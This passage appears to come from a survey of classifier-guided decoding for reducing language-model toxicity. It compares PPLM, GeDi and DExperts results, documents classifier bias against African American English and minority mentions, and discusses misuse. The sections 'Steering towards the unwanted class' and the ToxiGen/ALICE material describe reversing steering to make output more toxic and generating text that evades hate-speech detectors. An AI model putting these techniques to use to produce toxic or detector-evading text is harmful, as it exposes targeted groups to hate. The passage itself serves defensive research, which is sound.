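| GPT-3 | – | 57% |
| GPT-3 with GeDi | – | 21% |

GeDi reduced toxicity more than PPLM with sampling (p = 0.02), but there was no significant difference with greedy decoding (p = 0.87). This is possibly because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely toxic token, which GeDi's filter can remove altogether but PPLM can only make less probable. The larger GPT-3 was almost as toxic as GPT-2 on prompts chosen because they tended to elicit toxic text from GPT-2.

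A larger automatic test used 5,000 prompts, about a fifth of them toxic. With greedy decoding, GeDi cut the share of toxic continuations after harmless prompts from 5 to 1 percent for both GPT-2 and GPT-3. After toxic prompts, the share fell only from 79 percent to 67 percent for GPT-2 and 69 percent for GPT-3. As with sentiment, steering is much less effective when the prompt strongly favors the opposite of the intended attribute.

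When the guide wrote by itself under its "clean" code in this test, it produced toxic text after 10 percent of harmless prompts, twice the rate of unsteered GPT-2. It had been trained on online comments, and even the clean ones apparently had a tone that Perspective API scored as toxic. The guide can still make GPT-2 less toxic because GeDi contrasts the "clean" code with the "dirty" one, which cancels that tone.

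### Why the automatic scores disagree

Several groups tested PPLM on RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of prompts taken from web text that Krause and colleagues also used. The table gives the share of non-toxic prompts for which Perspective API rated at least one of several continuations toxic. The first row comes from the collection's creators. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reprints their figures beside its own.

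| Test | Base model | Texts per prompt | Unsteered | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators of the collection | GPT-2 | 25 | 48% | 17% | – |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | 25 | 44% | 25% | – |
| Krause and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 10 | 25% | 15% | 4% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 25 | 52% | 52% | 22% |

Across tests, PPLM's effect on toxicity ranges from a reduction of almost two thirds to no reduction. The base models are similar, so the choice of step size most likely explains the difference. GeDi reduced toxicity in both tests that included it.

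Welbl and colleagues then asked whether lower scores mean less toxic text. They combined training the base model on filtered data, discarding toxic drafts, and PPLM. With all three, only 1 percent of non-toxic prompts led to a toxic text. Human ratings of toxicity also fell, and annotators found little difference in grammar or coherence.

However, the high scores that remained became less reliable. Among texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75, annotators considered far fewer toxic after detoxification than before, and after the strongest measures most were false alarms. Identity terms often caused the false alarms. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2 percent of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

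Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of a model's texts, and 40 of them are really toxic. If detoxification removes 36 of the toxic texts and none of the false alarms, the classifier flags 14 texts, of which only four are toxic. Lowering the score further would mostly remove harmless text. For this reason, Welbl and colleagues doubt that further gains on such automatic measures would make models less toxic to readers.

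### The cost to dialects and minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured which groups these false alarms harm. They compared harmless tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. They also collected 1,000 harmless tweets that mention minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

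Their perplexity test measured how surprising real tweets are to the steered model, whereas the tests described so far used another model to score the steered model's output. A large increase in perplexity means that the steered model has become worse at predicting that kind of language. With GPT-2 Medium as the base model, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mention minorities.

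Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's weight, that ratio rose to nearly 400. The exact figure means little, because a few tokens with almost no probability can dominate the average, but stronger steering clearly widened the gap.

Their weights are hard to compare with the published ones. They used ω = 0.3 for the main perplexity test because the default of 30 made perplexity almost infinite. A weight of 0.3 would barely steer the text under GeDi's length-normalised formula, so their program probably applied the weight differently.

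Crowdworkers then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in African American English and 50 in White-Aligned English. PPLM, GeDi, further training on harmless text, and choosing the least toxic of ten drafts all reduced toxicity. All four methods also produced worse continuations of the African American English tweets than of the White-Aligned English ones, judged by topic, fluency and style. Topic suffered most, and raters preferred GeDi's text on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African American English. Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, but the human ratings agree with the perplexity test.

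Welbl and colleagues found similar gaps after filtering a model's training data with Perspective API. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models were worse at text about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering most worsened predictions of text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. These results come from filtering training data, not steering, but both methods use a toxicity classifier to select which text to suppress.

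They also showed that an automatic measure can show a false gap in toxicity between dialects. When tweets served as prompts, Perspective API detected toxic text after 22 percent of those in African American English and 14 percent of those in White-Aligned English, even with the filtered model. Human annotators found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects.

A small change in perplexity doesn't rule out serious bias, as a bound proved by Welbl and colleagues makes clear. Suppose a filter lets every finished text through with a probability of at least ε. For a text of n tokens, the average negative log-probability per token can then rise by at most

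−ln(ε) / n

With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, that is 0.046 nats, or an increase in perplexity of under 5 percent. A filter that discarded 99 of every 100 texts about women would stay within this limit.

### How the weight magnifies a biased score

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake harmless remarks in it for toxic ones. Also, many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the mere mention of a minority group as a sign of toxicity. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a collection of social-media posts in which over 93 percent of mentions of Jewish people occur in toxic text.

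The weighted distribution turns such errors into missing text. Suppose 75 percent of a base model's output is harmless text in the majority dialect, 20 percent is harmless text in a minority dialect, and 5 percent is toxic. A biased classifier gives the three kinds probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.10 of being non-toxic. Weighting whole texts then gives these shares:

| ω | Harmless, majority dialect | Harmless, minority dialect | Toxic |
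|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.007% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 1.2% | almost 0 |

At ω = 3, steering has removed nearly all the toxic text and about half of the text in the minority dialect. Raising ω to 10 removes little more toxicity, because almost none is left, but it cuts the dialect's remaining share by seven eighths. If the classifier gave both kinds of harmless text a score of 0.95, the minority dialect would make up about 21 percent of the output at both weights.

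The classifier can also rate harmful text as non-toxic. Suppose it gives a politely worded stereotype a non-toxicity score of 0.90. At ω = 10, steering multiplies the stereotype's probability relative to harmless text in the minority dialect by about 12.

A developer can limit the damage by choosing the lowest weight that removes enough toxicity, and by checking the output for missing dialects and topics as well as for insults. A lower weight doesn't correct the classifier's bias, though, which requires better labels or training methods. Xu and colleagues suggest changing how annotators label comments, which can make labels more expensive, and note that methods for learning from biased labels were still far from perfect in 2021. They expect the same problem in sentiment control, because sentiment data also contains racial bias.

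Speakers of African American English may have to switch dialect to get a sensible reply, and a model that avoids discussing a group can add to the stigma against it. Xu and colleagues give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Steering towards the unwanted class

The same formulas can make text more toxic or less toxic. PPLM can follow the gradient towards the toxic class instead of away from it. A user can swap the two control codes in GeDi, or the expert and the anti-expert in DExperts. Liu and colleagues used such a swap to steer text towards either positive or negative sentiment.

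With an ordinary classifier, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the weight give different results. Swapping the classes replaces p(a|x) with 1 − p(a|x), whereas reversing the sign replaces p(a|x)^ω with p(a|x)^(−ω). In the film example, *dull* scores 0.1 for positivity and *fine* scores 0.6. Swapping the classes at a weight of 1 multiplies the unsteered ratio of *dull*'s probability to *fine*'s by 2.25, while a weight of −1 multiplies it by 6. The two operations are equivalent for DExperts because its ratio compares one class directly with the other.

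Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use almost the same procedure that reduces toxicity to make a model's output more toxic. They regard such possibilities as inherent in general-purpose technology and believe that their work creates more value than risk. FUDGE also acknowledges that strong control methods could be misused to produce harmful text or misinformation, but considers the research worthwhile because the methods can also reduce the harmful biases of large models. Liu and colleagues write that any controllable method of detoxification carries this risk, and mention extremist texts. None of these judgements comes with an estimate of the risk or the benefit.

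What a user can do also depends on access to the base model.

| Method | Needed from the base model | Needed besides |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Weights, to compute hidden states and gradients | Word list or small classifier |
| FUDGE | Next-token probabilities | Prefix classifier |
| GeDi | Next-token probabilities | Class-conditional language model |
| DExperts | Next-token probabilities | Two fine-tuned language models |
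| Rejection sampling | Finished texts | Classifier of finished texts |

The 100 token probabilities that OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned were enough for GeDi and DExperts, but PPLM could not run through it. A company can therefore prevent outsiders from using PPLM by keeping its model's weights private. If it also withholds token probabilities, it can block the three methods that reweight tokens, but it can take neither measure once the weights are public.

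### Using the same technique to test hate-speech detectors

Hartvigsen and colleagues used steering defensively in ToxiGen, to improve detectors that flag harmless mentions of minorities and miss hate expressed without slurs. They used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half intended to be toxic and half harmless. Each group appears about equally often in both halves, so its name gives a detector trained on the set little evidence of toxicity. About 98 percent of the statements contain no profanity or slurs.

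Hartvigsen and colleagues generated most of the set, 260,012 statements, without a classifier, by giving GPT-3 example sentences and letting it write a similar one. For the other 14,174, they used ALICE, a form of weighted decoding that adds a toxicity classifier's log-probability to the language model's during beam search. ALICE steers against the prompt, favouring wording that the classifier rates as toxic after harmless examples and as harmless after toxic ones. In both cases, the result is likely to expose the classifier's mistakes.

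The comparison used 125 prompts, with one statement from each approach per prompt. The classifier misclassified 26.4 percent of the statements written with ALICE, compared with 16.8 percent of those written with prompting alone. After toxic prompts, ALICE also lowered human readers' average toxicity rating from 3.75 to 2.97 on a scale of 1 to 5. Steering had made many of these texts milder as well as harder to detect, so the classifier was partly right about them.

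Training two existing detectors on the data improved their performance on three collections of hate speech written by people. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector and test collection | Before | Prompted text only | ALICE text only | Both |
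|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| HateBERT, ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| HateBERT, DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, SocialBiasFrames | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, DynaHate | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

With equal amounts of each kind of text, steering had no consistent advantage over prompting on these collections. Combining the two usually worked best, though the combined set was presumably larger, which may explain some of the gain. ALICE had a clearer benefit on ToxiGen's own test set, where it raised HateBERT's score from 0.57 to 0.93, compared with 0.88 for prompted text. The statements in that set were made in the same way as the training data, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the classifier detects hate speech written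 by people.

Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their methods to spread machine-written hate speech. They still released the data and code, arguing that ignoring this risk would not remove it and that detectors need examples of such text.

### How much steering adds to misuse

ToxiGen suggests that classifier steering adds little to a person's ability to produce hateful text. Prompting a 2020 model without steering produced about 95 percent of the dataset, and readers found the prompted statements more toxic than the steered ones. Fine-tuning is another simple option for anyone who has a model's weights. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment test, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on negative film reviews produced negative text 76 percent of the time on its own, compared with 96 percent for the full DExperts method. GeDi and DExperts also both need a model already trained to write the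 unwanted kind of text. Steering can transfer that ability to a larger, more fluent model without fine-tuning it, but this matters less when people can prompt or fine-tune capable open-weight models directly.

The more specific risk is text that gets past a detector. ALICE's higher success rate is evidence of this risk, although the milder wording accounts for some of the difference. Defenders can train better detectors on the same text, so the balance between attack and defence probably depends on how often they update their detectors.

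PPLM, FUDGE, DExperts and ToxiGen all warn of possible misuse, but none cites a case of someone using steering to spread hate. They date from 2019 to 2022, so they are weak evidence about what people do with the open-weight models of 2026.

Developers now have many other ways to limit toxic output. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) reviews several, including filtered training data, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. Some developers also use separate safety classifiers, such as ShieldGemma and Llama Guard. These approaches still depend on someone's judgement of what is toxic, and Surana and colleagues note that human feedback can introduce the annotators' biases. They also cite evidence that both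 classifiers often miss hate expressed through metaphor.

In their own experiment, Surana and colleagues applied DExperts to GPT-2 Small, a very old model. Without steering, about 4.2 percent of continuations of non-toxic web prompts scored at least 0.5 on Perspective API, and with DExperts none did. On prompts from ToxiGen, 1.5 percent of the steered continuations still reached that score, which they interpret as a weakness against implicit hate.

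The comparison is loose, because the ToxiGen continuations were longer and the experiment had no unsteered texts from the same prompts. The true failure rate could also be well above 1.5 percent. Perspective API is one of the detectors that misclassified ToxiGen's statements, so it may have missed much of the implicit hate the experiment was meant to find. Steering also raised the time per text from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds, a large increase for a method that runs three small models instead of one.
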